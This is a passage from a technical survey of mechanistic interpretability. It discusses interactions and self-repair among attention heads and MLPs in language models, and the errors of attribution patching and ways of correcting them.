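A second experiment supports the same explanation. It moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one for each of six IOI heads with different roles, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The curvature formula predicts this, because the bypass change stays fixed while the component's own change grows.

The two rankings agreed even less in larger models. The correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. However, a rank correlation counts a swap between two irrelevant heads as much as a swap between two important ones, and large models have many heads with effects near zero. The low values are therefore good evidence that the full rankings differ, but they don't show how much the short lists of important heads differ.

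The agreement between noising and denoising under similar prompts may also have encouraged researchers to ignore interactions. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the two had nearly equal effects across attention heads, and their framework assumed no interaction. They corrupted each prompt by swapping a single pronoun, which keeps both changes in the formula small. However, using similar prompts does not always solve the problem. With swapped names in the IOI task, noising would leave all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26.

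Compiled Tracr programs are the extreme case, because most show no measurable interaction. In the 30 programs that do, INT is still zero for nearly half of the component and input pairs where patching changes the output. An interaction can arise in these programs only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed, for example by comparing two counts.

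### Self-repair

Name movers have small noising effects partly because other components change their output when a name mover is removed. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found are one example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

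They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, ignoring later layers. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and let later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input they need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it had in the intact model.

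McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, although the compensation was only partial on average. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random units and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups. They also noticed a different kind of compensation, in which late MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit by less when the ablated attention layer contributed less.

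Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified a cause of self-repair that needs no backup component. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer converts it into logits. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Suppose a stream gives a logit difference of 10, of which one head supplies 1, and removing that head also shrinks the stream by 15%. The new logit difference is 9 / 0.85, or about 10.6, so it rises even though the removed head was contributing to it.

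Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H10 in Pythia-160M. The head is in the last layer, and the model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel. No other head or MLP reads the head's output, so any repair must come from the final normalisation. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit difference even though the head's direct effect was positive, so a head's ablation effect can have the opposite sign to its direct effect.

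### Removing the name movers together with their backups

Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads contribute to the IOI behaviour. They set head outputs to zero and recorded how far the logit difference fell from 2.57, its value in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
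| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects within each group are close to additive. Ablating both groups together does almost twice the damage that the single scores predict, while the effects in a random set of the same size are roughly additive. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than the sum of all eleven single effects. Someone who tested the name movers as a group rather than one at a time would still have concluded that the model hardly needs them.

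Gong and colleagues devised conditional co-ablation to find such backups without knowing them beforehand. The researcher starts with a set of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and tests every other head as follows.

1. Ablate the candidate head in the intact model and record how the logits of the whole vocabulary change.
2. Ablate the three name movers and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
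3. Ablate the candidate as well and record how the logits change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This measure ignores shifts that raise all logits equally, which don't affect the model's predictions. A head that has the same effect in both states scores zero, however large that effect is. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes 283 runs in addition to the intact one and requires no gradients.

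They judged the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best gradient method applied to the intact model, a corrected form of attribution patching, reached 0.665, and single ablation 0.603. Despite its high score, conditional co-ablation ranks only four of the eight documented backups in its top 8, and about six in its top 20.

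Most of the gain comes from comparing two states of the model. Measuring the size of each head's effect only after removing the name movers gives 0.758, because heads that were important all along still rank highly. When Gong and colleagues instead used the difference between each head's gradient scores before and after the removal, they reached 0.938. The gradient method's failure on the intact model is therefore weak evidence against gradients in general, because the backup heads had little importance in that state.

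Gong and colleagues ran several controls:

- They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, in the size of the output change and in depth. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size does not expose the backups.
- All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a method that merely favoured late layers would do well. With only heads from those layers as candidates, the AUC was still 0.909.
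- They held the normalisation factors at their intact values during ablation. The backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983, because the apparent growth of other heads shrank.
- With the name movers ablated, they fixed the eight backups at their intact outputs so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The benchmark somewhat favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of dormant heads from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list, and single ablation scored 0.444. But a method with no ablation also did well. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and it scored 0.93 on the original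 list and 0.955 on the second. This doesn't contradict the proof that measurements of each head in the intact model can miss a dormant backup, because the correlation compares heads with one another.

Support from outside the IOI task is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score had the same sign as an independent measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by their own method did more damage than removing random heads in every model, but removing those chosen by the corrected gradient method, applied to the intact models, did slightly more damage on average.

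### Which backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this account. Three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are present, and their cross-interactions with the name movers are at most 0.02 in size. The effects of other backups do change. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, L10H6 and L11H9 gain 0.10 and 0.07, and L11H2 switches from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

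One possible explanation is the type of ablation, because Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted activations from a corrupted prompt. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with other replacements and found an AUC of 0.974 for mean ablation and 0.961 for resampling, so the type of ablation makes little difference to their ranking. This check is incomplete because their resampling used an activation from a random position in another IOI prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the matching corrupted prompt, which removes the repeated name and leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

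The choice of measure is a better explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues count only changes in the logit difference between the two names. The conditional co-ablation score counts changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup head's effect on this score lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore rise in the co-ablation ranking while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

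The averages conflict less than the results for individual heads seem to. In Gong and colleagues' data, ablating one backup head reduces the logit difference by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after the name movers are removed. The eight cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list average 0.13, and L11H2 alone accounts for more than half of their total, so the group can respond strongly even if three of its members do not. Neither study reports each head's change in logit difference under both types of ablation, which would settle how much each explanation contributes.

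The label "backup" may also cover too few heads. Gong and colleagues calculated each group's direct contribution towards the right name and away from the wrong one. Removing the name movers deletes a contribution of 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. So slightly more than half of the direct compensation comes from heads without the label. The negative name mover L10H7 probably accounts for a large part of that share, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its noising effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are removed.

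### Compensation without a switch

L10H7 pushes against the right answer in the intact model, and removing the name movers weakens that push. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. In their account, the compensating components respond to the ablated component at all times, not just after damage, with a fixed strength and often with the opposite sign. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

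A small linear example shows how this produces repair. Component A writes 2, and a later component B reads A and writes −1, which is half of A's output with the sign reversed. The output is 1. Ablating A removes 2 directly, but B then writes 0, so the output falls by only 1. Ablating B alone raises the output by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 1. The cross-interaction is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1. Two redundant components would also give a positive value, but here neither component can replace the other, so a positive cross-interaction does not by itself show redundancy.

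Ahmad and colleagues tested their account in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts about whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. If the later components switched on at some level of damage, their contributions would stay flat and then jump.

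Most later components changed linearly instead. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these changed in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps between them fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, and all seven opposed the removed signal.

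We can't assume the share of opposing components is typical of these models, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Gong and colleagues provide some independent support for the straight-line relation. They scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, and the average damage from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases would have been less even if the backups had become active only after the name movers failed.

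A fixed response does not make single scores add up. When a model had two main neurons, weakening both changed the later components more than weakening either one did. For small changes, the joint effect was also larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when they weaken only one.

### MLPs in the Greater-Than task

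Most of these measurements concern attention heads, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found interactions of both signs among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small. In the Greater-Than task, a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should be completed with a two-digit ending above 32. The output measure is the mean logit of the endings above that of the starting year minus the mean logit of the rest. They ablated an MLP by replacing its output with its average over corrupted prompts, in which the starting year ends in 01.

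Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. These effects add up to 0.891, but ablating both lowered the measure by 1.107. The difference of 0.216 is the cross-interaction, about a fifth of the joint effect. It was still 0.194 when the ablation used activations from each prompt's own corrupted partner instead of an averaged value, so averaging is not the cause.

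Earlier work on this circuit described the early MLPs largely as a chain, with MLP2 not relying on MLP1. A pure chain should give negative cross-interactions. MLP0 fits this pattern, with values between −0.29 and −0.39 for each of the next three MLPs, and the value for MLP1 with MLP3 is slightly negative (−0.04). But MLP2 has positive values with both MLP1 and MLP3 (0.134 with MLP3), from which Vaidyanathan and colleagues infer that MLP2's function overlaps with theirs. A later MLP that partly cancels an earlier one would also give a positive value, as in the linear example above, and the pairwise measurements aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

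Less evidence exists about ablating heads and MLPs together. Khemais zero-ablated one head and one MLP from different layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, separately and then jointly, and found that the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by a non-negligible amount. The test covered only three cases, each using the first head and the first MLP in the circuit.

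## How linear estimates of patching effects go wrong

Almost every result so far comes from exact patching. Attribution patching adds an estimation error on top of any interactions in the network. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, separates the error in each component's own score from the error that comes from adding the scores up.

### Own curvature and mixed terms

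Let dᵢ be the change that a patch makes to component i's activation in a clean run: the corrupted value minus the clean value. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and let Hᵢⱼ be the block of the Hessian with the second derivatives for components i and j. Patching every component in a set S then changes the output by

Y(S) − Y(∅) = Σ gᵢ·dᵢ + ½ Σ dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ + Σ dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ + higher-order terms

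The first two sums run over the components in S, and the third runs over the pairs. The left-hand side is negative when the output falls, so it is the joint effect with its sign reversed.

Attribution patching keeps only gᵢ·dᵢ. This differs from the exact effect of patching the component alone because it omits the component's own curvature, the term with Hᵢᵢ. The mixed terms with Hᵢⱼ appear only in joint patches, where each one equals, to second order, the pair's cross-interaction with its sign reversed.

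Two simple readouts show the errors separately. As before, A and B each write 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives scores and effects as drops in the output.

| Readout | Attribution score of A | Exact effect of A | Sum of both scores | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A² + B² | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| A × B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

For A² + B², the exact effects add up, but each score is twice the corresponding exact effect. The scores for A × B are each correct, but they sum to twice the joint effect. Checking the scores against exact single patches would therefore reveal the error for A² + B² but not the one for A × B.

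Attribution patching can't reveal the mixed terms. It estimates the effect of patching a set by multiplying the gradient by the combined change. This equals the sum of the single estimates, so the implied interaction is zero for any network. Detecting an interaction requires a second gradient, computed with another component already patched. Using gradient scores, Gong and colleagues reliably found the backup name movers only when they compared gradients from before and after removing the name movers.

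The expansion above assumes that no component in S reads from another, which is true of heads in the same layer. If one does, the scores also count the route between them twice, even in a linear network, as in the earlier chain from A to B.

A set of n components has n own-curvature terms but n(n − 1)/2 mixed terms, so the mixed terms can dominate in large sets, including large sets of active features. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares the two kinds of term in Qwen3-8B on IOI. For each head, it divides the square root of the sum of the squared mixed terms by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. After adjusting for the number of other heads, a typical mixed term is about one to two times the size of the head's own curvature. These ratios ignore the terms' signs, and some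 of the mixed terms would cancel in an actual joint patch.

### Saturation in a single sigmoid

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. It is a realistic example because an attention head uses a softmax to turn its token scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one token's score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid.

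| Input moves | Exact change | Gradient estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 4 to −4 | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.686 |
| from 0 to 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 4, the weight is 0.982 and the slope is 0.0177. The linear estimate multiplies this slope by the change of −8 and gives −0.141, about a seventh of the true change. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, so the second-order term, half of that times 8², adds −0.545 and recovers most of the missing effect.

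For a change from 0 to 4, the gradient estimate is too large instead, because the sigmoid is steepest at 0. The second derivative there is zero, so the second-order estimate is the same. Adding the third-order term of −1.333 would lower the estimate to −0.333, which has the wrong sign. A Taylor series is accurate for small changes, but adding terms can make the estimate worse when the change is large.

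Reversing the second patch, so that the input goes from 4 to 0, reverses the sign of the exact change but leaves its size at 0.482. The gradient estimate goes from 1.000 to −0.071. With gradient estimates, a component's own curvature can produce a gap between noising and denoising scores, as it does here, where a single sigmoid has no bypass to interact with. Such a gap therefore shows an interaction only if the scores are exact.

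### Failures found in 2023 and 2024

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, which are connections from one component to one later component, as in path patching. They compared the estimates with exact patching in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores had an R² of only 0.27.

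The line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. This inference is weak because scatter alone could explain the slope. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the standard deviations are almost equal, and scatter alone would produce a slope of about a half.

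The outlying edges give better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues moved the activation of one such edge gradually from clean to corrupted, and the output followed a concave curve, rising more slowly as the activation moved further. The gradient at the clean end therefore overstated the total change. The curves for the other outliers they checked had the same shape.

They also point out that attribution patching fails completely with KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far the patched model's probabilities are from the intact model's. KL divergence is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every attribution score is therefore zero, even for components that affect the output.

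In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied false negatives, components with a large exact effect but a small estimated effect. They found two main causes and designed AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching, to deal with both.

One cause of error is saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example. A head computes its attention scores by comparing a query vector at one position with a key vector at each position it can read. If the attention weights are saturated in the clean run, changing a query or key slightly has almost no effect on them, although replacing it completely may make the head attend to different positions. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key, then multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. It treats only the part of the network after the softmax as linear. For all queries and keys together, this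 takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* uses GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9, the estimate is 10, which raises the average, so the component no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer.

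Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explained why attribution patching had missed three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop recovered, using a prompt about which country a city is in. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot be the reason, although two indirect effects may have cancelled each other. Cancellation also depended heavily on the prompt pair and mattered less when they averaged over many pairs.

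### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They write the error for one component as

exact change − g·d = ½ dᵀHd + Φ

where Φ collects everything beyond second order. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the way from the clean to the corrupted activation, then |Φ| ≤ L₃‖d‖³/6. So for small patches the curvature term dominates, and for large ones Φ can.

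One study compared local and downstream curvature at the input z of an MLP neuron with activation function f. Across three model families, the second derivative of the model's output with respect to z was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the scores with f″(z) alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

These numbers do not establish the claim for neurons. If u = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

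d²Y/dz² = f″(z) · dY/du + f′(z)² · d²Y/du²

The first term is the local nonlinearity's contribution. It includes the factor dY/du, which varies from neuron to neuron, so a correction that used f″(z) without this factor would be poor even if the activation function caused the entire error.

Zhang and Wang found that in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of the attribution scores was 35.4% for neuron inputs but only 6.2% for neuron outputs. Kramár and colleagues had noted that an exact patch has the same effect at either point. The main difference is that the estimate for the input also treats the activation function as linear, which suggests that this approximation causes much of the error for inputs. The claim that the error arises downstream is better supported for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang scored the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax.

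Larger patches also had larger errors, as the expansion predicts. The median error was 4% to 7% for single heads across four models, but 45% for the whole residual stream in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2 small. The choice of output measure mattered much less. For neuron inputs in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 40.9% with the log-probability of the correct token, which most of the experiments used, and 38.9% with the logit difference.

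### A score for unreliable estimates

To flag bad estimates without exact patching, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2|g·d|)

A value near 0 means the second-order error is small compared with the estimate, and a value near 1 means the error could cancel the estimate or double it. In the sigmoid example, R is 3.9 for the patch from 4 to −4, which is a clear warning. For the patch from 0 to 4, R is exactly zero, although the estimate is more than twice the true change. R can only detect errors that show up in the second derivative at the starting point.

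In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score identified estimates that were off by more than 50% with a ROC-AUC of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components to recheck than for declaring estimates wrong.

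The false alarms may come mostly from small patches and small effects. When components were grouped by the size of the patch or of the exact effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in every group except the smallest quarter. A researcher knows the size of each patch in advance and could leave out the smallest ones, but can't filter by exact effect in the same way, because the method is meant to avoid measuring it.

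### Correcting the curvature

The same curvature term can correct the estimate:

corrected change = g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the formula only needs its product with d. A researcher first computes the gradient g in a way that allows further differentiation, then differentiates the number g·d with respect to the activation. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hd, which is multiplied by d to get the curvature term. Zhang and Wang found that the whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching on small models.

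For large patches, they split d into K equal steps and apply the corrected formula at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K². In the sigmoid example from 4 to −4, one step gives −0.686, two give −1.207 and four give −0.989, compared with the exact value of −0.964.

They measured each method's average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects across heads. They corrupted the prompts by replacing one token with a random one in the factual and Greater-Than tasks, and by swapping the names in IOI. The last column shows the error for integrated gradients, which averages gradients at ten points along the path from clean to corrupted.

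| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too costly |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |

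The correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama but only modestly for factual recall. For IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang say this is because the patches are too large for a second-order estimate from the clean run. Using five steps brings the error below that of attribution patching.

Patch size may not explain all of the error. Adding more steps or points should bring both methods closer to the exact effect. On Pythia-410M, however, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. On Gemma-2-2B, two different approximations agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both are off by about 40%. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the path these methods follow differs in some way from the exact patch.

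Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head L4H11 in GPT-2 small on IOI, and one correction step recovered part of the difference. The head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a search that kept the top 26 heads would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's R of 1.32 would have flagged it in advance. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, but their role labels should be treated with caution because they also describe L9H9 as a negative name mover and L10H7 as a name mover, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' findings. The scores do not depend on these labels.

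The correction also beat AtP\* on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. The median error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with a single correction step. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP\* from its description. They also scored the outputs of heads, while the attention fix in AtP\* is for queries and keys.

### Integrated gradients and the mixed terms

Integrated gradients has two versions that measure different things. The version in the table moves one head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value while everything else starts from the clean run. With enough points along this path, the average gradient times the change in activation equals the exact effect of patching that head. Each head needs its own path, so using ten points per head for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put the compute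 at about 25 GPU-days for one task.

The other version moves all the components at once and needs only one backward pass per point, however many components there are. Its scores include interactions, and to second order each component gets half of every mixed term it takes part in. For the readout A × B, both values fall from 2 to 0 together, so the average gradient for each component is 1 instead of 2. Each score is then 2, and the scores add up to the joint effect of 4. Moving A and B separately gives each the exact single effect of 4, and those add up to 8.

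When components interact, their scores can't both match the single effects and add up to the joint effect, so a researcher has to choose. The version that moves everything at once gives scores that add up if none of the components reads from another, but a score of 2 for A no longer predicts the effect of patching A alone.

The Hessian correction involves the same choice. Its definition uses only a component's own curvature, dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ. But in an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe a fast implementation that patches all components together and computes each correction from one shared Hessian-vector product. Taken literally, this would give dᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁d₁ + Hᵢ₂d₂ + …), which includes the mixed terms. For A × B, the correction would then change each score from 4 to 2, as when integrated gradients moves everything together.

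They otherwise leave out the mixed terms and say that measuring them would take a number of Hessian-vector products proportional to the square of the number of components. But n products are enough for n components, because a product with dᵢ alone gives component i's mixed terms with every other component. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144 products per prompt, although the result is still only a second-order estimate of the interactions.

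### Errors that share a sign

Zhang and colleagues developed Guided-AP, which corrects attribution scores with a small number of exact patches instead of second derivatives. The team included both people who wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Guided-AP relies on regularities in the errors. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error on test prompts, and each component tended to have similar errors across prompts. Many errors on a single prompt also had the same sign.

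For the neurons of one MLP layer, the method works as follows.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a sample of 64 neurons evenly from the groups.
3. Patch these 64 exactly and take the median of their errors.
4. Add this median to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
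5. Spend the remaining 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

On Gemma-2-9B, the corrected scores had 17% to 26% less error than scores from a method that used the same computing time only to run exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction needed a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for IOI on Gemma.

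How concentrated the errors are seems to depend on the kind of component. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and exactly patching a few hundred neurons with the largest estimates only lowered the IOI error from 1.47% to 1.29% of the total effect. Guided-AP lowered it to 0.95%. Correcting the 256 largest estimates with Hessian-vector products or integrated gradients left the error at 1.31% or more and took far longer. Most of the error was evidently in the many neurons with smaller estimates, which exact patching and these corrections did not address.

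Errors that share a sign matter little when ranking estimates but much more when summing them. If all the effects have the same sign, adding the same amount to every estimate does not change their order. Suppose each of the layer's 14,336 neurons has an error of size e. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and their sum is typically about √14,336, or 120, times e. If all the errors have the same sign, the sum is 14,336 times e. If three quarters have one sign and the rest have the other, the sum is still 7,168 times e.

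At least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in 43% of the combinations of prompt and layer for IOI, 51% for factual recall and 47% for subject-verb agreement. Errors can still add up after averaging over prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, the sum of the average errors was 81% to 96% as large as the sum of their absolute values, so little of the error cancelled. But if a few heads account for most of the error, the percentages could be this high even if only those heads' errors share a sign.

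A single curved function downstream of the whole layer would give the errors a common sign. If the output depends on the sum of the neurons' contributions through a function that bends downwards, every neuron's own-curvature term is negative. The mixed terms come from the same curvature, and they are negative for every pair of neurons whose contributions change in the same direction. When the single-neuron errors share a sign, the estimate of the joint effect may therefore be off by even more. Guided-AP can't correct the error from the mixed terms, because it learns from exact patches of single components. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit when a researcher intervenes on many components together.

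Learning errors from earlier prompts was less dependable. With exact measurements from 50 groups of prompts, the method reduced the error in estimates of heads' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without exact patching on the new prompts. But it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements came mostly from prompts on which a head had a large estimate, so the learned error may not have been typical of that head.

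### Rankings are often good anyway

Attribution patching remains popular because researchers mostly use it to find important components, and it can rank components correctly even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. Although its estimates fit the effects of edges only weakly, Syed and colleagues found that on two of three tasks it recovered known circuits better than ACDC, which tests edges by exact patching. Running ACDC afterwards on the edges that attribution patching had kept improved the result further.

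Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including methods that patch random or fixed groups of components, except their own AtP\*. It did only slightly worse on a pair of unrelated text passages, where the patches were much less targeted. False negatives were a small minority, and finding 90% of the important components took much less compute than finding all of them.

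The size of the errors in attribution patching scores can be a poor guide to how well the method ranks heads. Zhang and Wang ranked all heads by attribution patching and by exact patching, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. The highest correlation, 0.72, was for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, where the scores of the top heads were off by more than 50%. The lowest, 0.35, was for Pythia-410M on IOI, where they were off by 22%. A correlation of 0.35 means that the two methods agree on the order of about two thirds of all pairs of heads. For GPT-2 small on IOI, attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads, and adding one correction step found all 20 but barely changed the overall correlation.

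Estimates for small components can also be accurate in size. Zhang and Wang also scored about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996 before any correction, although a few features with large effects can dominate such a correlation.

Linear scores can also be computed without gradients. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) held the attention weights and neuron activations of a single run fixed, so they could trace contributions through the network as sums. They scored each component by how strongly its output feeds into later attention heads or MLPs, then removed that output from what those later components read. Within each layer, the scores and the resulting damage had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.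 Because they removed one component's output at a time, the result supports using linear scores to rank components, but it does not test whether the scores can be added to predict the effect of removing several outputs together. Their method also gave first-layer components a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task. Only a comparison with a matched control prompt separated these components from the ones in the known circuit.

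## What changes when many features are active at once

Interactions matter little when a researcher removes one feature at a time, but 100 active features form 4,950 pairs. Even if each pair interacts only weakly, the interactions could add up to more than the features' separate effects. Whether they do depends mostly on their signs, because positive and negative interactions offset each other.

### How pair terms add up

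Suppose a researcher patches n features together. Each feature has an effect of 1 when patched alone, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has an interaction of size 0.01, which corresponds to one mixed term of the Taylor expansion.

| Features patched | Pairs | Sum of single effects | Sum of pair terms, same sign | Typical sum of pair terms, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
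| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 49.5 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 31,125 | 250 | 311 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 7.1 |

If all the pair terms have the same sign, their sum grows roughly as n², while the sum of the single effects grows only as n. The interactions are negligible for 10 features but exceed the sum of the single effects for 250. If the signs are random, the sum of the pair terms typically grows only as the square root of the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to n. The interactions then stay below 1% of the sum of the single effects, however many features are patched.

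If the single effects also have random signs, their sum grows only as √n. The sum of the random pair terms would then eventually become as large, though in this example that would take about 20,000 features.

This argument is not a finding about real models. It assumes that all pair terms have the same size, that this size stays constant as n grows, and that groups of three or more add nothing. In real models, the signs of these terms are unlikely to be all equal or fully random. In the indirect object identification circuit, for example, each pair's sign depended on the roles of its two heads.

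In this argument, n is the number of features patched, while load is the number of features active. A high load gives the researcher more features to patch. It could also change the effect of patching a single feature, though this depends on superposition.

### The size of the interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of a feature j as its own activation plus interference from the other active features:

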